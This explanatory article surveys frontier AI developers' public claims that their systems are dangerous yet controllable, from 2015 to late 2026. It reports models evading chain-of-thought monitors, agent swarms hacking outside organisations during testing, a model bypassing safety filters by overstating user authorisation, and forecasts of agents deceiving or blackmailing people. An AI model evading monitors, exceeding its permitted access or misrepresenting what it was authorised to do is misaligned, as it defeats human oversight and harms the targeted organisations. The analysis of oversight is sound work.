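# AI developers' claims that their systems are dangerous and that they can be controlled

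## What do AI developers claim about danger and about control?

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence publicly warn that it could cause a catastrophe, and they also tell customers, investors and governments that they can build and release it safely. A danger claim is a developer's statement that its systems, or those it expects to build, could cause severe harm, and a control claim is a developer's statement that it can keep that harm acceptably unlikely. Developers have made both kinds of claim for about a decade, sometimes in the same document.

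Most of these statements come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Older AI systems did one job each, but a general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and draft a contract. The best-known frontier developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. OpenAI and Anthropic get most of the attention because their leaders have issued the most prominent recent warnings. ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both said over a single weekend in September 2026 that the industry should move more slowly.

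### How a model reaches the public

Developers train a model's behaviour rather than write it line by line. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that AI is "grown more than designed". He explained that developers repeat a simple optimisation step an immense number of times, using immense computing power, and that the result sometimes surprises them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two versions of Claude, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes a typical process. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Anthropic first trained the model on text from the public internet, other datasets and material generated by other models. It then trained the model further to act as an assistant with the values it wants. During this process, staff tested successive snapshots, including a "helpful-only" version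 with no safeguards. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, and outside evaluators ran some.

A safeguard is any measure a developer takes to prevent harm from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring its behaviour or restricting who may use it. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to anyone and has filters that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of those filters in Mythos and gives direct access only to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the company's current top models, which are split in the same way.

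A company can use a model internally well before releasing it to the public, so OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out separate safeguards for three stages: research, where staff confine the model to a sealed-off test environment called a sandbox; internal use by employees; and release to outside customers.

A claim that a system can be controlled is a claim about the size of its residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Developers do not promise that this risk will be zero. OpenAI ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards in a published policy, or safety framework, called the *Preparedness Framework*. It requires risk to be "sufficiently minimized" before a highly capable model is released. The company's leadership decides what is sufficient, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight from a board committee.

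### Two statements from one company

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch, OpenAI told the public that Astra was "better aligned" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. Alignment is the work of getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards. Three days later, Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer.

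The launch notice compares one finished model with the model before it, while Pachocki was writing about how fast every company can go on building bigger ones, so the two documents don't flatly contradict each other. They agree on the most worrying point of fact, which is that OpenAI's models are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI disclosed at launch that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its written chain of thought (the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, which OpenAI reads for signs of trouble), and it sometimes succeeded in evading the monitors when testers pushed it to. Pachocki likewise wrote that OpenAI can rely on this kind of monitoring less and less. This leaves a hard question about why a company would release a model that it finds harder to monitor. OpenAI's answer at launch was that the evasion came largely from tests in which it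 had instructed the model to evade, and that Astra overstepped security and safety limits less often than Sol overall.

### Questions that the debate runs together

Arguments about whether developers contradict themselves often go wrong because the two sides have different claims in mind.

A developer can claim that present risks are under control while warning of future danger. Anthropic did both in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. A risk report is a developer's written argument about how much catastrophic risk its models pose. Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and added that it would have to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks low. By September 2026, with Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after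 incidents in cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors with little human direction, as the line between present and future. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), stated that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement is not happening today. Fortune (2026) reported that, in OpenAI's research on its own agents, more than half of the successful tasks that took the agents between four and eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. Pachocki strongly expects that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement.

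Axios' *Behind the Curtain* pointed out that the big companies work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, and have early training data on later models months in advance. A warning about future systems that sounds speculative to the public may therefore describe something an employee has already seen. Readers have no way to tell, which is a reason neither to dismiss such a warning nor to take it on trust.

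The claimed dangers also differ in who or what does the harm. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system for bad ends, such as a group that wants help making a pathogen. Loss of control is harm done by an AI system acting against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop. News reports tend to sort doomsday scenarios into these two groups. The International AI Safety Report 2026 has a wider scheme, which IISD summarised as malicious use, malfunctions (both ordinary unreliability and possible loss of control), and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. More than 100 independent experts guided the report, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*.

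The difference matters because a safeguard against misuse may do nothing about loss of control. Vetting customers keeps criminals away from Mythos, but it does not restrain a model that oversteps its task while the developer's own staff are testing it. This happened in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that a combination of its models had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up, and within days Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. Some observers noted that people had disabled some of the guardrails, ABC7 reported. These cases meet half of the definition of loss of control, because the models went against their developers' intentions but the companies still run them and can switch them off.

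Pachocki expects the boundary between misuse and loss of control to blur, because an agent that someone has trained and instructed to do harm is likely to go further than that person meant. If he is right, a developer with weak defences against loss of control will also have a gap in its defences against misuse, even if those are otherwise good.

"Dangerous" can also refer to what a model can do or to what it tends to do. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its framework, because, given suitable tools and access, it can discover new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack through them, with no need for step-by-step human direction. That rating describes ability, and a model with that ability might never attack anyone. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI making the same combination of claims about Astra's successor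 in November. OpenAI rated that model Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, and released it with "our strongest safeguards yet".

Claims about a model's tendencies need different evidence. Lehane defines misalignment as a model pursuing an objective in ways that violate human intent or established boundaries, and says this requires neither consciousness nor malice. Anthropic's findings on Mythos 5.1 fit that definition well. Its monitoring caught the model working around safety filters and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, or fewer than 100 per million, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal. Pachocki goes much further, predicting that some agents will pursue their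 own objectives and bargain with, trick or blackmail people to reach them. The monitoring results for Mythos 5.1 do not establish that forecast.

Amodei warned in September that AI agents acting as a swarm might be capable of seizing the internet within six to twelve months unless companies spent more time on safeguards, ABC7 reported. Because he said "might" and "unless", the warning would not be wrong if companies did spend the time and nothing happened. A claim that something could happen is almost impossible to refute, so danger claims are more useful when they include a date, a probability or a described capability. Anthropic's head of alignment science gave a probability, putting his personal odds that AI kills humanity within the next decade at over 10%. His figure is compatible with the company's rating of "low", because that rating covers its current models and his estimate covers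 everything that anyone might build in ten years. It is also one person's judgement, with no past cases to calibrate it against. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei concedes that people who are sceptical of these risks may turn out to be right.

It also matters whose AI is under discussion. Pachocki's sentence is about every lab, including OpenAI. He says the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences against other people's AI, and Lehane expects models from around the world, including those that anyone can download, to approach today's frontier. A company can therefore consistently hold that its own product is under control and that the technology is not. This position is somewhat convenient, because the company can warn about the whole industry without admitting any particular fault in the product it sells.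 Some control claims are more about the company than about any model. When Lehane promises that OpenAI will slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard, the public has to judge whether the people in charge would really do it with competitors close behind.

### Three readings of the two claims

Building something dangerous is not a contradiction in itself. On one reading, though, developers' claims about danger and control do contradict each other, because a company that does not know how to align or monitor powerful AI cannot also know that its powerful AI is acceptably safe. Axios asked the popular version of this question: why would anyone who fears such a technology race to build it? Anthropic acknowledges that its position looks odd. Its constitution for Claude, quoted in *AI could be one of the most dangerous technologies in history* (Padmanabhan, 2026), describes AI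 as possibly "one of the most world-altering and potentially dangerous technologies in human history" and then says that Anthropic is developing it. To show a contradiction, a critic has to find a danger claim and a control claim about the same systems, period and kind of harm. Monitoring is the most promising place to look, because OpenAI counts it among Astra's layers of protection while reporting that it works less well than it did.

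A second reading is that the claims are sincere and compatible. On this reading, the developers believe that the risk is real, that it is small for the models they have released, and that it will grow unless safeguards improve faster than capabilities. This requires two strong assumptions, that the safeguards work about as well as the companies report and that the companies are willing to stop if the safeguards fall short.

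The third reading is that the claims are strategic, and that developers tell each audience whatever serves their own interests. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, noted that within one fortnight both companies published papers calling for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed for initial public offerings (the first sale of a company's shares on a stock exchange). In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts, analysts and former government evaluators similarly said that the companies appear to want public favour and to set the terms for their own safety rules. Anthropic replied that it has called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. The fear that machines will take control is also much older than the companies, though they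 could still use it for marketing. The British mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from people.

The strategic reading does not rule out either of the others, because a statement can be both sincere and good for business. Lehane comes close to saying this when he describes strong safeguards as part of what widespread adoption of AI requires. Executives would write that whether they believed it or only wanted the sales, so motive and truth need separate tests. Suppose that OpenAI published Astra's Critical rating partly to impress buyers. An outside tester with enough access could still find out whether the model can break into well-protected systems, but the result wouldn't show why OpenAI published the rating. What the company tells people in private and what it does when caution costs it money are better evidence of its motive.

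## What have developers said in public since 2015?

OpenAI made both claims in its launch announcement in December 2015. Its founders, who included Sam Altman and Elon Musk, wrote that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society and "equally hard to imagine" how much damage it could do if people built or used it incorrectly. They presented the organisation itself as the safeguard, because a non-profit laboratory with no need to earn a return could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests.

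Developers have since said the dangers are closer and described them more specifically. Their claims about control have changed less evenly. Early on, they mostly promised to behave well themselves. By November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both telling governments that good behaviour by one company would not be enough.

### From founding promises to the extinction statement

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It feared that work on AGI would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to AGI first. It wrote that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

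That promise is fairly concrete, although OpenAI kept the decision about whether a rival qualified. In the same charter, OpenAI said it had to be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocacy alone would be insufficient. More than four years before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI was warning against a race while planning to be near the front of it.

OpenAI asked little of others at this stage. In April 2018 Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, told the US House of Representatives that researchers, companies and policy-makers should agree on ethical norms, which could later become "templates for law" (Clark, 2018). The following year OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Altman (2026) later called this fear "a misplaced worry" in *Our principles*.

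Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, published its views on safety in March 2023. It wrote that nobody knew how to train very powerful AI systems to be robustly helpful, honest and harmless, and that AI might have a very large impact within a decade. It did not claim to know how hard the problem was. It said existing methods might nearly be enough if the problem was easy, but avoiding catastrophe would take a great deal of work if it was harder. It also said that safety might be "an essentially unsolvable problem", in which case its job would be to gather the evidence and warn others.

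On May 16, 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He asked Congress for an agency to license the most capable models, along with safety standards and independent audits. He also defended GPT-4, which OpenAI was selling, testifying that the company believed it was more likely to answer truthfully and refuse harmful requests than any comparable model in wide use. OpenAI made a similar comparison when it launched Astra in 2026. Such comparisons help customers choose between models, but they don't show whether a model is safe enough.

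Six days later Altman, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist at the time, Ilya Sutskever, wrote about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They expected such systems to have "power beyond any technology yet created", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. They wanted strict standards for superintelligence but warned against applying similar standards to technology far below that level. This distinction seems reasonable, since a rule meant for superintelligence would make little sense for a chatbot, but it also meant that the strictest rules OpenAI asked for would not apply to anything it sold at the time.

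The best-known danger claim is a one-sentence statement that the non-profit Center for AI Safety published on May 30, 2023. It called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Associated Press reported that more than 350 researchers and executives signed it, including Altman and Amodei. Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, also signed, but Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not. The statement gave no date, probability or mechanism and asked for no particular policy, so it committed the companies to nothing. This lack of detail probably helped so many people agree to it.

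### Confidence in 2024 and 2025

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, made the boldest claim about control in these years. He told a forum in Seoul in August 2024 that as models become more capable, "they become in a lot of ways more controllable too" (Bernama, 2024). This is plausible if "controllable" means that a better model follows complicated instructions more faithfully. But it is a poor guide to whether people can see what the model is doing. Two years later, OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

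OpenAI described its general approach more carefully in 2025. *How we think about safety and alignment* treats safety as a science that developers learn partly by releasing systems, since theory alone cannot predict every problem. OpenAI uses several safeguards so that one may catch what another misses. It also aims to find methods that become more effective as models improve, though Pachocki's warnings in 2026 suggest that it had not yet found them.

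Around the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Anthropic said that unless developers train models very carefully, the models can deceive their users and pursue goals in unintended ways, even when the training seems innocuous. By then, more than 16 frontier companies had committed to follow safety plans. Anthropic wanted governments to enforce transparency about those plans and to help measure the risks, including through outside evaluators, whereas seven years earlier Clark had been asking for norms.

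### January to June 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei described the dangers of what he calls "powerful AI". He defined this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could be one to two years away, or considerably further.

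He explained why this would be dangerous by asking readers to imagine a new country of 50 million such geniuses appearing in about 2027. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, quotes the five worries that followed. The country might have hostile aims of its own. Terrorists might use its talents, or a dictator or rogue company might use them to seize power. Even if the country were peaceful, it might cause mass unemployment, and the speed of change might destabilise societies indirectly.

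Amodei rejected the argument that AI will inevitably seek power and destroy humanity. He thought a weaker argument was enough: some AI systems will behave in focused and persistent ways, some of that behaviour will be destructive, and if people cannot control such systems well, the result is "a recipe for existential danger". Among possible misuses of AI, he worried most about biology. He saw a serious risk of a biological attack with casualties in the millions or more, Axios reported, though he would bet against one happening as soon as it became widely possible. He also named AI companies as a risk, because they could use their products to manipulate an enormous number of users.

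Amodei's forecasts deserve some attention but not deference. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recalled that in early 2025 Amodei had expected AI to write up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. That was largely right about Anthropic, but at most other businesses the share was 20% to 40%. Someone who works at a frontier developer may see capabilities early and still overestimate how fast others will use them.

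In January, Amodei claimed that people could overcome the risks if they acted decisively and carefully, and wrote that "our odds are good". The first defence he proposed was better ways to train and steer models, including the written constitution that Anthropic uses for Claude. He wanted governments to set limited rules, with stronger ones only if there was stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger". He also wanted to spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier, as Lawfare noted. He rejected a slowdown as untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on regardless.

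Mowshowitz agreed that powerful AI could get out of control, but thought Amodei caricatured people more worried than himself and then asked for too little. Harlan Stewart, a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, complained that AI companies reverse the burden of proof by demanding definitive evidence of disaster before they change course, when they ought to be showing that their projects are safe. This is a strong objection to waiting for evidence, because the evidence might be the disaster itself. Amodei would presumably reply that premature rules cause a backlash and can backfire, which could be true even if Stewart is right.

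By June, Anthropic's warnings centred on recursive self-improvement. In a blog post, Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro reported that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. They thought this was leading towards recursive self-improvement, which they wrote had not arrived but could come "sooner than most institutions are prepared for" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much progress, so the figures are better evidence of a change in how Anthropic works than of how close recursive self-improvement is.

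Favaro and Clark supported a pause if several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop under the same conditions. Anthropic therefore did not have to stop until its competitors did. Nolan's article ran under a less conditional headline about Anthropic urging a global pause. Nolan pointed out that in February the company had scrapped a pledge never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate.

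By 2026, Amodei was asking more of governments. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that AI was moving much faster than political institutions could, and compared those institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a day to say hello. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and for government power to block dangerous models.

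OpenAI's leaders sounded calmer that spring. Altman wrote in April that no AI lab could ensure a good future alone. If a model made it easier to create a new pathogen, for example, he wrote that society would need broad defences. He expected periods when developers would have to work with governments to solve serious safety problems before going further. In June, OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* was optimistic about AI and "clear-eyed about the risks", and said that powerful systems must remain under human control.

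### The calls to slow down

Amodei changed his position on September 12, a few days after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face.

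The second reason supports a more careful argument than the one in headlines about AI seizing the internet. The July swarm did little economic damage. Amodei warned that in the next 6 to 12 months, a swarm just as misaligned but more capable might do far more by hijacking computers on a huge scale. His forecast therefore depends on capabilities growing quickly while alignment fails to improve. The incident is good evidence about alignment in the summer of 2026, but much weaker evidence about how capable a swarm will be the following year.

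Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, treated Amodei's essay as a reversal of his January view that slowing down was impossible. It was a reversal, but Amodei had also said in January that concrete evidence of danger could justify stronger action, and he now thought he had some. He said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He argued that researchers can learn a lot from current models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

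He said that pacing does not mean halting training. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. He asked governments to require the same of other companies, and asked companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Such an agreement would need government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. He also wanted democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Puel considered the steps that Anthropic could take on its own to be modest.

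On September 23, Altman addressed the UN Security Council at what was reportedly its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he named two main dangers: people losing control of the future to AI, and AI concentrating power in too few hands. He was vaguer than Amodei about timing, saying that AI "feels different in recent weeks and months". He promised that OpenAI would slow down unilaterally in future, as he said it had in the past. He wanted others to adopt common standards for testing, risk assessment and human oversight, and to report incidents quickly.

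Altman also told the Council that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. Taken literally, this is much stricter than OpenAI's own framework, which accepts some residual risk, but he may have meant it as an aim. According to Stanciuc, he also made a more usable proposal, that a company should have to make a convincing case, before training a model, that people will keep control of it. That puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Stewart wanted, and resembles the pledge that Anthropic had dropped in February.

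On November 30, both companies published new proposals. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman wrote that the company "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future. They wanted frontier developers to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. These limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They also called it imperative to continue building smarter AI.

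Their argument for limits goes further than most earlier warnings. Even with a perfectly aligned AI, they wrote, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). If that is right, better alignment cannot be the whole solution, because some of the danger comes from the gap in ability between AI and people. The claim is also hard to reconcile with what Kwon said in 2024.

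OpenAI proposed measuring progress with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and basing the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Perplexity could at most measure how capable a model is, so regulators would need other evidence to decide whether its safeguards worked.

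Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the post as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is about right as a description of what OpenAI had agreed to by the end of November, but it is somewhat unfair to the principle, which would bind companies if someone set a threshold and enforced it.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was more optimistic about what careful engineering can do. He argued that the size of the risks depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and that although nobody can reduce the risks to zero, with the right choices "we can make them very small". He still considered stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. This is recognisably the company's 2023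 position, but he did not specify what evidence would convince the company to stop.

Anthropic's CEO proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also impose speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to control the pace of frontier development more generally. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he thought states should mostly be free to go further than federal law. As a small step towards a speed limit, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve later models' capabilities.

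Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported much of the proposed law but objected that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful work will make AI turn out well. The objection seems correct about the phrase "very small". Amodei gives good reasons to think that choices affect the risk, but they could affect it a great deal without reducing it to an acceptable level.

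### Companies that speak differently

Google DeepMind's leaders have mostly made their claims about danger in technical language. In an April 2025 paper, its researchers considered it plausible that AGI would arrive by 2030 and could cause severe harm, up to the permanent destruction of humanity. They proposed two layers of defence against misaligned AI: training meant to produce an aligned model, and monitoring and access controls in case the training fails. These claims are close to Anthropic's, but Google DeepMind has promoted them far less in public.

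Meta has been more divided. LeCun publicly ridiculed the idea that AI threatens human existence. But in July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence was in sight and would raise new safety concerns. He promised to be rigorous about mitigating them and careful about what Meta released openly. In August 2026, Meta disclosed that one of its models had found ways around another company's digital security.

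Microsoft announced a superintelligence team in November 2025, days after OpenAI warned of potentially catastrophic risks. Its head, Mustafa Suleyman, promised "humanist superintelligence" that would serve people, with safety guardrails developed alongside its capabilities, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. He also asked how anyone could contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than its makers. At that point, Microsoft was mainly describing the kind of AI it intended to build, which is weak evidence that it could control such a system.

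Musk has probably moved faster than anyone else between saying that AI is dangerous and saying that it can be controlled. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, on the grounds that such AI posed "profound risks to society and humanity". That July he launched xAI to build such systems. His theory of control was that a maximally curious AI would want to preserve humanity because people are interesting, which is more a hope about the system's motives than a safeguard. In September 2026, Puel reported, Musk and Altman backed Amodei's call to slow down.

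Nvidia sells chips to most of these companies, so it profits when they keep building. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and accused him of believing that AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Huang argued that safe development has to happen in the open. Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei denied wanting to keep AI for his own company and called open source a "red herring" because large language models are fundamentally opaque. Huang is right that outsiders can examine a model more easily when they can download it. But they still can't predict its behaviour by reading it, as they could with ordinary software, and anyone who downloads it can also remove its safeguards.

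The table compares representative claims. Most of the other companies' statements predate the incidents of summer 2026, which may partly explain their milder tone.

| Company | Danger claim | Control claim | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A race to AGI could leave no time for safety precautions | OpenAI will stop competing and help a safety-conscious project that gets close first | April 2018 |
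| OpenAI | Superintelligence may be beyond human control even if it is aligned | Shared limits, with proof of safeguards before each capability threshold | November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Nobody knows how to make very powerful AI robustly safe | Anthropic will find out how hard the problem is, and sound the alarm if it is unsolvable | March 2023 |
| Anthropic | A misaligned swarm might be able to take over the internet in 6–12 months | Slower progress and embedded outside evaluators | September 2026 |
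| Anthropic | Careless choices could lead to misuse or loss of control | The right choices can make the risks "very small" | November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and cause severe harm | Safer training, backed by monitoring and access controls | April 2025 |
| Meta | Superintelligence will raise novel safety concerns | Rigorous mitigation and care over what it releases openly | July 2025 |
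| Microsoft | Nobody has shown how to contain a system that keeps getting smarter | "Humanist superintelligence" with guardrails | November 2025 |
| xAI | Powerful AI poses profound risks to humanity (Musk, before founding xAI) | A maximally curious AI will want to preserve people | March and July 2023 |
| Nvidia | Huang rejects Anthropic's account of the danger | Open development makes AI safer | June 2025 |

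## Why do developers build systems they call dangerous?

Developers most often answer that someone will build powerful AI anyway, so careful people should do it first. They also argue that safety researchers need the strongest models, that a leading company can influence laws and competitors, that the benefits are too great to give up, that democracies must stay ahead of autocracies, and that one company cannot end the race by leaving it.

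Developers also have a commercial motive. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Commercial pressure doesn't justify building these systems, so the moral case has to rest on the other arguments.

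### Someone will build it anyway

In January 2026, Amodei wrote that the formula for powerful AI is so simple that its creation was probably inevitable once people had invented the transistor. "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." The full argument needs two more premises:

1. If a careful company does not build powerful AI, others will build it nearly as fast.
2. Catastrophe is less likely if a careful company is in the lead.
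3. This company is more careful than the ones that would otherwise lead.
4. Therefore, the company makes catastrophe less likely by building powerful AI.

Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before he quit in the summer of 2026, thinks the company's founders sincerely believed something like the second and third premises. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he writes that they thought the world would be better off if the people developing AGI understood its risks and would make real sacrifices to avoid them. Coxon described the same belief less kindly when he resigned, saying that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they think no rival will act as responsibly.

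The third premise should make people suspicious, because every company can believe that it is the careful one and at most one can be right. Companies that all reason this way will race each other.

The conclusion also does not follow from the three premises, because a company that joins the race may make everyone else develop AI faster.

### A small model of the argument

The total risk can be written as a sum:

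*risk if the company takes part = risk if it abstains − risk removed by its care + risk added by a faster race*

Taking part lowers the total risk only if the company's care removes more risk than the faster race adds. Suppose, hypothetically, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if the company abstains, its care removes 3 percentage points, and the faster race adds 4. If the company takes part, the chance is 20 − 3 + 4 = 21%, so it has raised the risk by one percentage point even though it may be the most careful developer.

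The 3 points might come from multiplying two guesses, a 30% chance that this company is in front at the critical moment and a risk that is 10 points lower if it is. Somebody who puts that chance at 50% would get 5 points instead of 3, and a total of 19%. So a fairly modest disagreement about who will be in front is enough to change the company's estimated effect from harmful to helpful.

Nobody has measured any of these quantities. The closest thing to data on the first is surveys of opinion. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation, in which over half put at least a 10% chance on human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The survey covers the risk with all the current companies present, whereas the model requires an estimate of the risk if one of them had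 stayed out.

It is just as uncertain how much a developer's care helps. People can compare how often today's models misbehave, but they don't know how well such a comparison predicts what a superintelligence would do. According to Nolan, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, said in September that Anthropic had not worked out how to align a superintelligence and was not clearly on course to do so.

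Some precautions also require a large lead. A company that is well ahead can pause to work on alignment before its rivals catch up. CA23 (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, infers from Anthropic's behaviour in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that this is the company's real plan, and expects its lead to be less than a month. If that is about right, the company would have very little time to work on a problem that its own specialist calls unsolved.

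On the race, the developers' best defence is Amodei's first premise, that others would build the same thing almost as fast. If so, one company's presence adds little speed and therefore little risk. But even by Amodei's account, racing adds some risk. "Nearly as fast" leaves room for a delay of some months, and by September he thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. In a passage of his January essay that Mowshowitz quotes, he also granted that a fiercer race will leave companies less and less able to concentrate on "autonomy risks", his term for the dangers of AI acting on its own.

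### Did each new company speed up the race?

Critics say this has already happened several times. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each began with a founder's warning about how AI might go wrong, and each became another well-funded competitor.

Zarkesh describes how Anthropic's thinking shifted. At first the company was unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Then it planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Later, it came to see pushing the frontier as desirable. He does not put this down to bad faith. If you think your company will do more good than its competitors, you have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and compromising on safety to do so becomes easier to justify. It disturbed him that the bar seemed so high for any decision that risked falling behind.

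Zarkesh also lists ways Anthropic may have sped up other developers, according to *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火*, a Chinese summary of his letter by 杨 (2026). Competitive pressure from Anthropic may have led OpenAI and Google to focus more on recursive self-improvement. Its models may also have helped Chinese developers through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. These mechanisms are plausible, but neither Zarkesh nor Anthropic can observe how the past few years would have gone without the company.

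Amodei replies that rivals would have come along anyway. That is easier to believe about the industry as a whole than about the exact speed of each company. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic improves its rivals' behaviour, because a company that can change how carefully its competitors work can probably also change how fast they work. To hold both views, a developer has to think that it influences safety more than speed.

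Instead of leading or abstaining, a company could follow the leaders closely without trying to pass them, which was roughly Anthropic's earlier plan. In the made-up example, such a company might remove only 2 points of risk but add only 1, leaving the risk at 19%, lower than if it led or stayed out. Anthropic's defenders could answer that followers have less money, talent and influence, so their care might remove almost no risk.

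### What does a place at the frontier allow?

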